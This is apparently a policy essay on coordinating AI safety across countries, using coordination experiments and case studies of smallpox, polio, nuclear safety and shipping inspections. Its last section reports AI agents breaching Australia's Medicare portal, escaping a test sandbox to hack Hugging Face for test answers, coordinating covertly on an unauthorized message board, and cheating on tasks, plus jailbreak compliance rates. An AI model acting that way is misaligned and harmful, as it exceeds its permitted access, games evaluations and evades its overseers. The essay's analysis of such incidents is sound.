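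The collapse also depends on one person being able to lower everyone's earnings. Crawford describes a related game in which each player's earnings depended on the group's median effort and fell as the player's own effort moved further from it. With minor exceptions, groups of nine settled on the median from their first round. But no player in that game gained by doing slightly less than the others, so it doesn't test Cornes and Hartley's warning that an almost weakest-link good tempts every party to cut its effort.

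### What restores effort

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reviews later attempts to prevent the collapse. Lowering the cost of effort or raising rewards improved results in groups of four, though not to the highest level. Communication and leadership worked in very small groups but had mixed results in somewhat larger ones. Weber added players slowly to an existing group, which reliably kept effort above the minimum in groups of up to nine but rarely raised it to the maximum. This gives some support for starting an AI agreement with two or three states and admitting others gradually.

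Riedl and colleagues' own remedy was to let players choose their partners. Groups of 8 and 24 played 30 rounds with the same payoffs, counted in points. In one version, everybody's earnings depended on the whole group. In the other, two players interacted only if both agreed, and a player's earnings depended on the smallest effort among that player and their partners. The experimenters multiplied these earnings by the share of the group with whom the player interacted, so a player with fewer partners earned less from the same smallest effort.

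Suppose seven people in a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. If everyone interacts, the seven earn 10 points each and the eighth earns 70. If the seven exclude the eighth, each earns six-sevenths of 130, or about 111 points, and the eighth earns nothing.

In the groups of eight, effort over the whole game averaged 6.85 when players could choose their partners and 4.00 when they couldn't. In nine of the ten groups that could choose, everyone reached 7 within the first ten rounds. Only three of the eight groups that couldn't choose ever kept everyone at 7 for long. Groups of 24 quickly reached the maximum when they could choose, but never coordinated well when they couldn't. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* reports a similar benefit in a simpler game, where each player chooses between a safe option and a joint project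 that can fail.

Players enforced high effort by excluding partners who put in too little. When a player put in less effort than a partner, and the least of all that partner's contacts, the partner excluded them in the next round 38.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the player had put in at least as much as the partner. About 72% of those excluded for the lowest effort then raised it, and by the end exclusion was rare. Slightly more than half of the players who excluded a partner initially lost money by doing so.

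These results seem to support Trager and colleagues' proposal that certified states should restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. But exclusion in the game both punishes the laggard and protects the others from the laggard's low effort. The published version of the experiment, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), found that letting players choose their partners helped even when exclusion didn't materially affect the excluded player, so protection may matter more than punishment.

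For many AI dangers, a trade ban would punish a lax country without protecting anyone. The game is better evidence for excluding a lax country when the danger spreads through ties that exclusion would cut, such as sales of access to an unsafe model or shared computer networks.

### Who pays under the best-shot rule

Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, had two players contribute in turn to a best-shot good. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player and each further unit five cents less than the one before, while every unit cost its contributor 82 cents. A lone contributor would stop at four units, since a fifth would be worth only 80 cents, and would earn $0.42 while the free-rider earned $3.70. The two players would earn the most together if one gave 12 units, but that player would lose $1.14.

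In theory, the player who moves first should give nothing and leave the other to provide four units. Each person played ten rounds in the same position against different opponents. Roth and Erev report in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995) that by the tenth round the predicted outcome was the most common one, whether or not the players knew each other's payoffs. When they did know, they reached it faster, and every first mover had learned to give nothing by the tenth round. Knowing that the other player would earn about a ninth as much didn't make first movers more generous.

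This is surprising, because people often refuse very unequal outcomes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The theory predicts a very lopsided division there too, but in Roth and Erev's data the most common proposals were still close to an even split after ten rounds.

The difference may depend on what other choices the players had. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, had 126 students play 14 rounds in changing pairs. Some played a best-shot game, moving in turn, and others played a summation game, moving either in turn or simultaneously. In every version, the theory predicts that one player will pay for everything. Over the last five rounds, this happened in 61% of the best-shot games, but in only 17% of the summation games played in turn and 1% of those played simultaneously.

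Under summation, players tended to give similar amounts. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people resist an unequal result when an alternative would be more equal and better for the player who is worse off. Two players can split the cost of a summation good without waste, but under the best-shot rule the smaller contribution adds nothing, so it is harder to call free-riding unfair. Varian's prediction that a player can profit under summation by committing to give nothing therefore did poorly, even though his reasoning about incentives was correct. The same tactic worked well under the best-shot rule, where 10 of the 21 first movers gave nothing throughout the last five rounds.

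Despite more free-riding, players provided at least as much of the good under the best-shot rule as in the two summation games. The average level in the last five rounds was 7.3 units under the best-shot rule, compared with 6.6 and 7.2 in the summation games. All three averages were far below the 17 units that would have maximized the players' combined earnings.

The results also support Cornes and Hartley's point that the party with the most to gain from a good need not be the one that pays for it. In Andreoni and colleagues' best-shot game, the first mover valued the good slightly more, but the second mover usually paid for it.

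### When nobody knows how much is enough

The games above have smooth payoffs, but a catastrophe may have a threshold, so that contributions just short of it leave everybody exposed. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups of ten people could avoid a shared loss by contributing enough in total. When players knew that the threshold was 150 tokens, 80% of the groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the success rate fell to 7%, and the average group gave about 77 tokens instead of 151.

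A known threshold makes each person's contribution decisive. If nine people have given 135 tokens, the tenth can save everyone by giving 15. When the threshold is uncertain, each token only slightly raises the chance of success. If failure costs each player €15 and one more token in the uncertain range raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, that token is worth about 15 cents to the person who gives it and €1.50 to the group. If a token costs 50 cents, nobody has a selfish reason to give it.

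Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fails when it is large, with an abrupt change between the two. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* reports that groups do worst when they don't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, though early and credible commitments help. The probabilities are also unknown for AI, since nobody knows how much precaution would prevent a loss of control or has reliable odds for the possible amounts.

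The evidence on summation is mixed, however. When experimenters in Vienna ran a very similar game, groups succeeded 60% of the time with a known threshold and 50% with an uncertain one, a difference that could be due to chance. The Vienna players mostly kept the promises they had made beforehand, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave much less than they had pledged when the threshold was uncertain.

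The Vienna experimenters also tried a weakest-link version, in which all ten players had to reach the threshold individually. Nine groups in ten succeeded when everyone knew the threshold was 15 tokens each. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the average chance of success was 15%. Average contributions were about as high, but a few people gave little or nothing, and nobody else could make up for them. Promises also made a large difference, since only 30% of groups had reached the known threshold before players could exchange them.

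Like Varian's negligence rule, this result favours a precise common standard for AI developers. But agreeing on a standard doesn't establish where the true threshold lies, so a country that doubts whether the agreed precautions are sufficient, or necessary, is still playing the uncertain version of the game.

### From students to governments

The most hopeful results depend on practice. Fixed pairs had several rounds to learn to trust each other, and players who could choose their partners could exclude someone and later take them back. States would have no such practice with an AI catastrophe that happens only once, so people's first choices may be a better guide. In Riedl and colleagues' groups of eight without a choice of partners, 11% of players chose the lowest effort in the first round. At that rate, about 20% of pairs and 60% of groups of eight would include at least one player who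 chose the lowest effort.

States get some practice from smaller incidents and from other agreements, and they can negotiate for years before they act. Governments also make decisions in groups. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which five teams coordinated better than five individuals, which suggests that games played by individual students may underestimate how well governments coordinate.

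In other respects the games are probably too optimistic. The players in the weakest-link games all had the same costs and benefits, knew the payoffs exactly, and received a truthful report of the smallest effort after every round. Governments, by contrast, disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a lax one can conceal what its developers are doing. The models predict that unequal parties will do worse than equal ones under the weakest-link rule, and these experiments give no reason to doubt it.

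Small stakes are harder to interpret. Van Huyck and colleagues' players could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, so they lost very little when their effort was wasted, yet they still stopped making the effort. A government that feared losing a military advantage would have much more to lose, both from being the only careful one and from a catastrophe. We can't infer which fear would prevail from an experiment with a few dollars at stake.

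## Historical cases from disease control, nuclear safety and shipping

Governments have faced versions of this problem before. The eradication of smallpox shows how other countries can help the weakest contributor, and how reluctant they may be to pay. Nuclear safety shows why a country may fail to share a safety method even when sharing it would protect that country too. Shipping shows how strict jurisdictions respond when companies move to lax ones.

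### Smallpox and polio

In 1966 smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in January 1967, when the disease was still endemic, or constantly present, in 31 countries. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

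Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, shows why this outcome depended on the weakest programme. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. With a fully effective vaccine, a country stops transmission once it has vaccinated a share of its people equal to

p* = 1 − 1/R₀.

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share of people who must be immune to stop its spread, p*, is 83%. For a disease twice as infectious, it is 92%. Each country's contribution is its vaccination rate pᵢ, and eradication follows a weakest-link rule with a threshold, because the disease disappears from the world only if min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ p*.

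Vaccination also works like Brooks's inner dyke. The United States had already protected its own people this way, but keeping out a disease it no longer had cost it about $150 million in 1968, in vaccinations, lost work and border checks. Eradication ended those costs. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, put the cost of the campaign at $298 million, of which the endemic countries paid about $200 million and international donors $98 million. The United States therefore saved more in one year than international donors spent over the entire thirteen-year campaign.

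A country may be the weakest link because it is unwilling or unable to do more. Barrett's model explains why a country might be unwilling. Suppose eradication is worth 10 to each of ten countries, nine have eliminated the disease, and the tenth would have to spend 15 to do the same. The world would gain 100, but the tenth country will refuse unless the others pay at least a third of the cost. It also has less to fear from the disease by then, because it imports fewer infections.

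The main obstacle to eradicating smallpox was a lack of capacity. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that the endemic countries had good reason to eliminate the disease, but some were unable to. India's national programme, which began in 1959, failed largely for administrative reasons. Vaccinators with quotas to fill vaccinated the same schoolchildren repeatedly and missed children who were not at school. Some districts reached 90% coverage and still had outbreaks.

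Outside help was cheap but hard to obtain. The WHO approved the first budget for the intensified campaign, about $50,000 per country, by two votes. In the first seven years, cash from all donors came to less than $200,000 a year, though governments also gave vaccine and staff. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as observing that the endemic countries could bear most of the cost because it was little more than they already spent on controlling the disease. In the economic models, a party with as much to gain as the United States would have paid for the weak programmes without hesitation. The campaign still nearly failed, so those models may overstate how readily countries give aid.

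The technical contributions to smallpox eradication followed the best-shot rule. A freeze-dried vaccine, developed in the early 1950s, needed no refrigeration. A new forked needle cost half a cent and let each vial vaccinate four times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes. These inventions made the work easier for the weakest programmes, but those programmes still had to do it. Edward Jenner announced his vaccine in 1798, almost 180 years before it had been used successfully everywhere.

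The campaign to eradicate polio suffered a serious setback after most countries had succeeded. It began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, and by 2003 it had cut the number of endemic countries from 125 to six. Then leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility, and stopped taking part. The European Union declined to pay for vaccination in the rest of Nigeria because it thought the money would be wasted, much as airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model stop screening when another airline is careless. Polio spread to ten other African countries and to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia.

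Only Afghanistan and Pakistan still have endemic wild polio. Pakistan recorded 31 cases in 2025, down from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). But Afghanistan had recorded 42 by 23 October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reported a funding gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029, largely because the United States and other rich countries had reduced foreign aid. The deadline for ending wild polio is now 2027, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*.

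The polio campaign has been hugely successful at preventing paralysis, and each country's effort added to that success. But none of this progress has yet met the goal of letting everyone stop vaccinating. The aggregation rule therefore depends on the goal as well as the danger. Similarly, a safeguard that most AI developers adopt could greatly reduce the number of harmful incidents without ruling out a catastrophic one.

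Smallpox was unusually easy to find and contain. Everyone who caught it developed a recognizable rash, and it spread slowly enough for health workers to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. From 1973 the eradication campaign concentrated on searching for cases in the last five endemic countries. Polio, by contrast, often infects people without symptoms, and one strain circulated in Sudan for more than three years while official surveillance indicators looked satisfactory. A dangerous AI project may be at least as hard to detect as polio, and a published model can't be contained by any equivalent of vaccinating the people around a patient.

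The incentives also differ, because no country profited from keeping smallpox, and most of the weak programmes belonged to poor countries that welcomed help. The United States and China both profit from frontier AI and have the money to make it safe. Eradication also let everyone stop paying for protection, whereas AI safeguards would have to last as long as anyone can build dangerous systems. The case for helping a weak contributor is therefore strongest for smaller countries that acquire capable models without the staff to supervise them.

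### Weapon safety between rivals

An accidental nuclear explosion endangers every country, partly because a government might mistake it for an attack. Each nuclear state reduces this risk by guarding its own weapons, so the total roughly follows the product formula. As with AI, inventing a safety device is a best-shot contribution, but installing it is not.

One such device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the use of a weapon until someone enters a code. Another is a sensor that can distinguish a weapon's normal flight from a fall off a truck. A country that has these devices would seem to have every reason to share them, even with an enemy. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, examines why the United States sometimes did so and sometimes refused:

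| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Enmity alone doesn't explain this pattern. The United States helped the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis but refused China in the 1990s, when relations were much calmer. Earlier studies pointed to the political damage of helping a rival and the risk of encouraging more countries to build nuclear weapons. A state with safer weapons might also feel free to deploy them more aggressively.

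Ding adds an explanation based on the technology itself. An engineer can describe the idea of a coded lock without discussing any particular warhead. A more complex device has to work closely with the rest of the weapon, and much of the skill is tacit, which means people learn it by working together and can't easily write it down. Sharing such a device requires the two sides to talk in detail, and a careless answer could reveal how a weapon works or how to disable it. Ding argues that scientists can pass on this knowledge safely only after extensive technical cooperation has built trust.

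American and Chinese scientists cooperated in areas less sensitive than weapon safety. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. That eagerness and some contact between scientists were evidently not enough to get complex weapon-safety technology transferred.

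Four cases are too few to separate trust from other explanations. Russia already had a vast arsenal and advanced designs, so American engineers could teach it little that would make it more dangerous. China and Pakistan had smaller arsenals and more to learn. No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident, but we can't tell how much the devices the United States shared contributed to that record.

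Ding's argument still exposes a gap in the best-shot rule, because a safeguard that engineers must adapt to the details of a rival's model may never reach the developer that needs it most. Such a safeguard is like the complex devices, whereas a test for dangerous AI abilities that fits in a published paper is more like the idea of a coded lock. Rival governments that want to share safeguards that need adapting in a crisis would have to let their engineers start working together well before it.

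Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are both in the hands of a few parties, since nine states have nuclear weapons and only a few companies lead in AI. But warheads normally sit unused, as their owners hope they will, while companies run AI systems all day for profit, so AI safeguards have to withstand constant commercial pressure. A nuclear explosion would also be noticed at once, and governments could still decide not to go to war over it. An AI system that had escaped control might go undetected for some time, and could keep doing harm whatever governments decided.

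### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, sent radioactive material across Europe and damaged confidence in nuclear power far beyond the areas where the material fell. On 15 May 1989, reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. According to WANO, the accident had shown operators that they could not work only within their own companies or countries.

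Each operator's contribution was the care it took at its own plants. The physical damage from a reactor accident falls mostly on the surrounding region, so the harm from separate accidents roughly adds up, as under the summation rule. Reputation is closer to the weakest-link rule, because people may judge all reactors by the worst-run plant. A careful operator in France or Japan could lose public support, and perhaps its licence to build, because of an accident in a country it had never dealt with, so it had a commercial reason to help the weakest operators.

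The main form of help is peer review, in which experts from other operators inspect a plant and discuss its faults with the managers. The first review took place in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary. WANO also sends support missions to plants with particular problems. Membership is voluntary, yet every commercial operator belongs. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, Peter Prozesky of WANO attributes much of the organisation's effect to peer pressure. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes that the programmes are strictly confidential. Confidentiality probably makes operators more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a badly run plant has improved.

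Universal membership in WANO didn't prevent the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. WANO then set up a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries to strengthen its work. Nobody knows how many accidents its peer reviews have prevented. The case is better evidence that a shared reputation can bring rivals into one organization than that such an organization can keep its weakest member safe.

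AI companies may have a similar interest in one another's conduct, since a catastrophe caused by one of them could turn governments against them all. They might act on that interest without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. American reactor operators founded their own safety institute after the much less harmful accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and WANO later modelled many of its programmes on the institute's.

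However, electricity companies in different countries rarely compete for the same customers, so they lose little by sharing what they learn. AI developers compete directly, and a frank account of a failure could help a rival. A reactor also stays in one place and runs for decades, so inspectors have time to return and check on repairs. WANO took three years to found and another three to conduct its first review, and AI developers would replace their models many times in those six years. The nuclear industry was also able to learn from Chernobyl, but developers might not get that chance after a loss of control over AI.

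### Flags of convenience and port inspections

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can often choose that country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run large open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners. Critics call these "flags of convenience", because an owner who finds one country's rules on safety or crews' pay too expensive can register the ship in another without changing its route. The registry collects a fee, so it has a reason to keep its rules attractive to owners. This is the kind of evasion that Lancieri and colleagues describe.

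Each shipping registry contributes by making its own ships safe. Damage from shipwrecks adds up, as in the summation model, but the owner of a dangerous ship will look for the registry with the laxest checks. For the worst ships, safety is therefore closer to a weakest-link problem, as it is when attackers choose their target.

Strict countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections in 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 members, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and the members can ban a persistent offender from their ports. They also rank flags on white, grey and black lists, using the record of inspections and detentions over three years.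 The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the ten blacklisted flags, including these five:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | Detentions above which a flag is blacklisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | 15 |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | 21 |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | 25 |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 12% | 46 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11% | 35 |

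Across all flags, inspectors detained ships in 4.18% of inspections in 2025, up from 4.03% in 2024, and Paris MoU members banned 19 ships (Paris MoU, 2026). An inspected ship under Cameroon's flag was nearly eight times as likely to be detained as the average inspected ship.

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are not on the blacklist, so a flag that is convenient for foreign owners isn't necessarily lax. Port inspections may be part of the reason. Owners lose money while a ship is held in port, so a registry with a bad record becomes less attractive to owners who trade with Europe. The inspections also help countries that don't inspect ships themselves, because a ship repaired for a visit to Rotterdam is safer on its next voyage to West Africa.

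It is harder to show that inspections have reduced accidents. The Tokyo MoU, a similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, covered 19,980 ships in 2025. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* credits it with helping to eliminate substandard shipping, citing a fall in casualty rates and their strong correlation with detention rates. But newer ships and better navigation could lower both rates without inspections. A detention rate can also rise either because ships are worse or because inspections are stricter. An owner whose ship is banned from Europe can still use it elsewhere.

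For AI, the nearest equivalent of a port is a large market such as the EU, or the group of certified states that Trager and colleagues propose. The shipping case suggests that such a market can discipline a lax jurisdiction whose companies need access to it. It would have less influence over a developer that gives its model away.

Banning a ship keeps the danger away from the port and deprives the owner of business, but banning an AI model may only deprive its developer of business. Inspectors can also check a ship's fire doors against a known standard, and they see enough ships each year to identify the worst flag states. There are far fewer frontier models and no settled list of defects to check for, and there may be no series of small disasters from which to calculate an accident rate before a large one happens.

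### The bias in known endings

People tend to study smallpox because the campaign to eradicate it succeeded. *Smallpox Eradication* by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, lists seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign has worked. The attempt to eradicate malaria cost more than $2 billion and failed. Someone who knew only about smallpox would greatly overestimate how often the world manages to strengthen its weakest link.

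The nuclear record has a more troubling bias. If an accidental explosion had led to a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about the failure of weapon safety. Every history of a danger to all humanity comes from a world that survived it, so the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence of good protection than it seems. Shipping suffers least from this problem because the world can survive the loss of a ship, which allows inspectors to record thousands of successes and failures each year.

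## Observed AI cases: how failures and models cross borders

Port inspectors can draw on records of thousands of ships, but much less evidence exists for frontier AI. It consists of a few incidents from 2026, some estimates of how quickly models spread, and a small number of tests comparing developers' safeguards. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so conclusions about large failures have to be drawn from these small cases.

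### Four incidents

American politicians who warn about an AI race usually see China as the careless party. All four of these incidents came from American developers:

| Incident in 2026 | What got out | From | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki, spring | Agents that took over the site to exchange messages | OpenAI | The site's owner |
| Medicare portal, June | An agent that broke into a government website | OpenAI | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
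| Hugging Face, July | Agents that broke into another company's systems | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and the owners of four accounts on other services |
| Three organizations, summer | A model that gained unauthorized access | Anthropic | The three organizations |

The Medicare breach is the clearest case of harm crossing a national border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, an AI system that works through a task with little supervision, was researching medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme,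 and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The Australian prime minister's office and the main security officials learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Passing on that email faster could have saved only the last nine days. To find out before OpenAI's email, Australian officials would have had to detect the intrusion themselves or have a law that made OpenAI report it sooner.

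The agent's route resembles the game in which an attacker looks for the least protected target. Whatever stopped it at the health institute protected only the institute, and Medicare's website was weaker. But the institute's success also shows that a potential victim can sometimes protect itself without the developer's help, like the owner on Brooks's square island.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)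 reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would mandate breach reporting and create a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary.

The Hugging Face incident was more serious technically, but it is a weaker example of a failure crossing a border. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share open-weight models and datasets. It has users worldwide, but its headquarters are in New York, so the immediate harm passed from one American company to another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous system had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed the police. It found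 no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, with some safeguards turned down for the test. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat. It also brought in investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

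When Hugging Face first reported the attack, it did not know which model was behind it. A foreign ministry in the same position might well have suspected a rival state. The incident channel between the United States and China could help prevent this kind of mistake if the developer quickly works out what happened and tells its own government. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have been far too slow for the channel to help.

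In the German case, the agents occupied a dormant wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They stole nothing and did no measurable harm. But outside researchers discovered the activity before OpenAI or the European regulator did, which suggests that similar incidents may have gone unnoticed. The Anthropic case and the Hugging Face breach both led to questions from the EU. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

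### Rules that begin at release

American rules on reporting AI incidents have been lax. In July 2025 only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, but those laws may not cover even the Hugging Face breach.

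The three states share a definition of "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The breach may meet some of these conditions, but it is doubtful that it meets them all. Arnold and Llerena object that a government often needs the report to judge whether the conditions apply.

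European law is stricter, but it has a similar gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. The gap exists because the relevant duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. TNW notes that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an unreleased research model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

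China's binding rules concentrate on services offered to the public, so they would also apply poorly to an internal test. Ranking jurisdictions from lax to strict is therefore not much help here. The ranking mostly compares what governments require before or after a release, and at least two of the four failures involved systems that were not operating as public products. Nearly every jurisdiction was lax about such systems, and the most capable systems were running in the United States.

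This fits the earlier formula pᵢ = cᵢuᵢ, in which a jurisdiction's risk depends on the chance that somebody there has a dangerous system and on how carefully they manage it. However, four incidents can't show that American developers are more dangerous than Chinese ones. We know about these cases largely because the companies searched their records and published what they found, or because outsiders could investigate. Suppose developers in one country have ten incidents and disclose half of them, while developers in another have twenty and disclose one in twenty. The public record will show five incidents from the first country and one from the second, although the second had twice as many.

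### How soon others catch up

The incidents so far began with the leading developers. Whether laxer developers could soon cause similar failures depends on how quickly their models catch up. Open-weight models matter most because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated this delay with an index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch compares the date when any model first reached a given score with the date when an open-weight model did. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, published in October 2025, found an average gap of about three months. A 2024 Epoch report compared results on separate benchmarks and found gaps of 5 to 22 months. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models, which now include the best open-weight ones, had been an average of seven months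 behind American models since 2023. The two recent averages may differ because some of the leading open-weight models in that period were American.

At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. If a gap of three to seven months applied to the models that OpenAI was testing in July, a system with similar abilities would become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI had turned down its models' safeguards for the test, and users can do the same to an open-weight model, which makes the comparison closer.

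These dates could easily be too early. Epoch's index measures general ability, and a model can match another's average score while being much worse at a long and difficult hacking task. The index also measures the delay from a model's public release. A developer may have had the model for months by then, and OpenAI never meant to release its prototype. The delay between the first dangerous system and the first open-weight equivalent is therefore probably longer than the published figures, but only the leading developers could estimate by how much.

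A delay of this length gives defenders some time, but only if somebody warns them. Services Australia would have lost about three months of that time before anyone at the agency knew what had happened to its website.

### Chinese models in American companies

Once a developer publishes a model, it can spread far beyond the developer's country. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, by the news site The Record, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the chairs' examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models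 out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

Well-known examples show that adoption happens, but not how common it is or how much harm it has done. The committee chairs also have a political interest in the answer, since they want American companies to buy American models. Still, if companies choose models mainly for price and performance, as the report suggests, the market will do little to filter out models with weak safeguards.

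This spillover is unusual because the people exposed to it have chosen it. An American company that builds its customer service on a Chinese model takes on the model's faults, and the US government can forbid the practice. A ban would work reasonably well against hidden flaws or unreliable behaviour, so it is another inner dyke. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model to attack an American hospital, a danger that does not depend on how many law-abiding companies use the model.

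Foreign open-weight models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face began to investigate the July attack, it first tried leading models from commercial providers. Their safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' systems could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. A Chinese model therefore helped an American company recover from an attack by American models. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it does mean that the strictest safeguards do not always protect people best.

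### Differences between companies and between countries

If the weakest link is a jurisdiction, models from lax jurisdictions should have worse safeguards than models from strict ones. A US government test seems to support this. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

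That is a very large gap, but it compares one Chinese company with two American ones that are among the more careful. The comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse because of Chinese rules, the company's priorities, or a smaller budget for safeguards. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American AI to win customers from Chinese AI, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation but not to dismiss the result.

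Newer tests show how much developers can differ within a single country. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 scenarios. These are the three best-known leading models and the two with the worst results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
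| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

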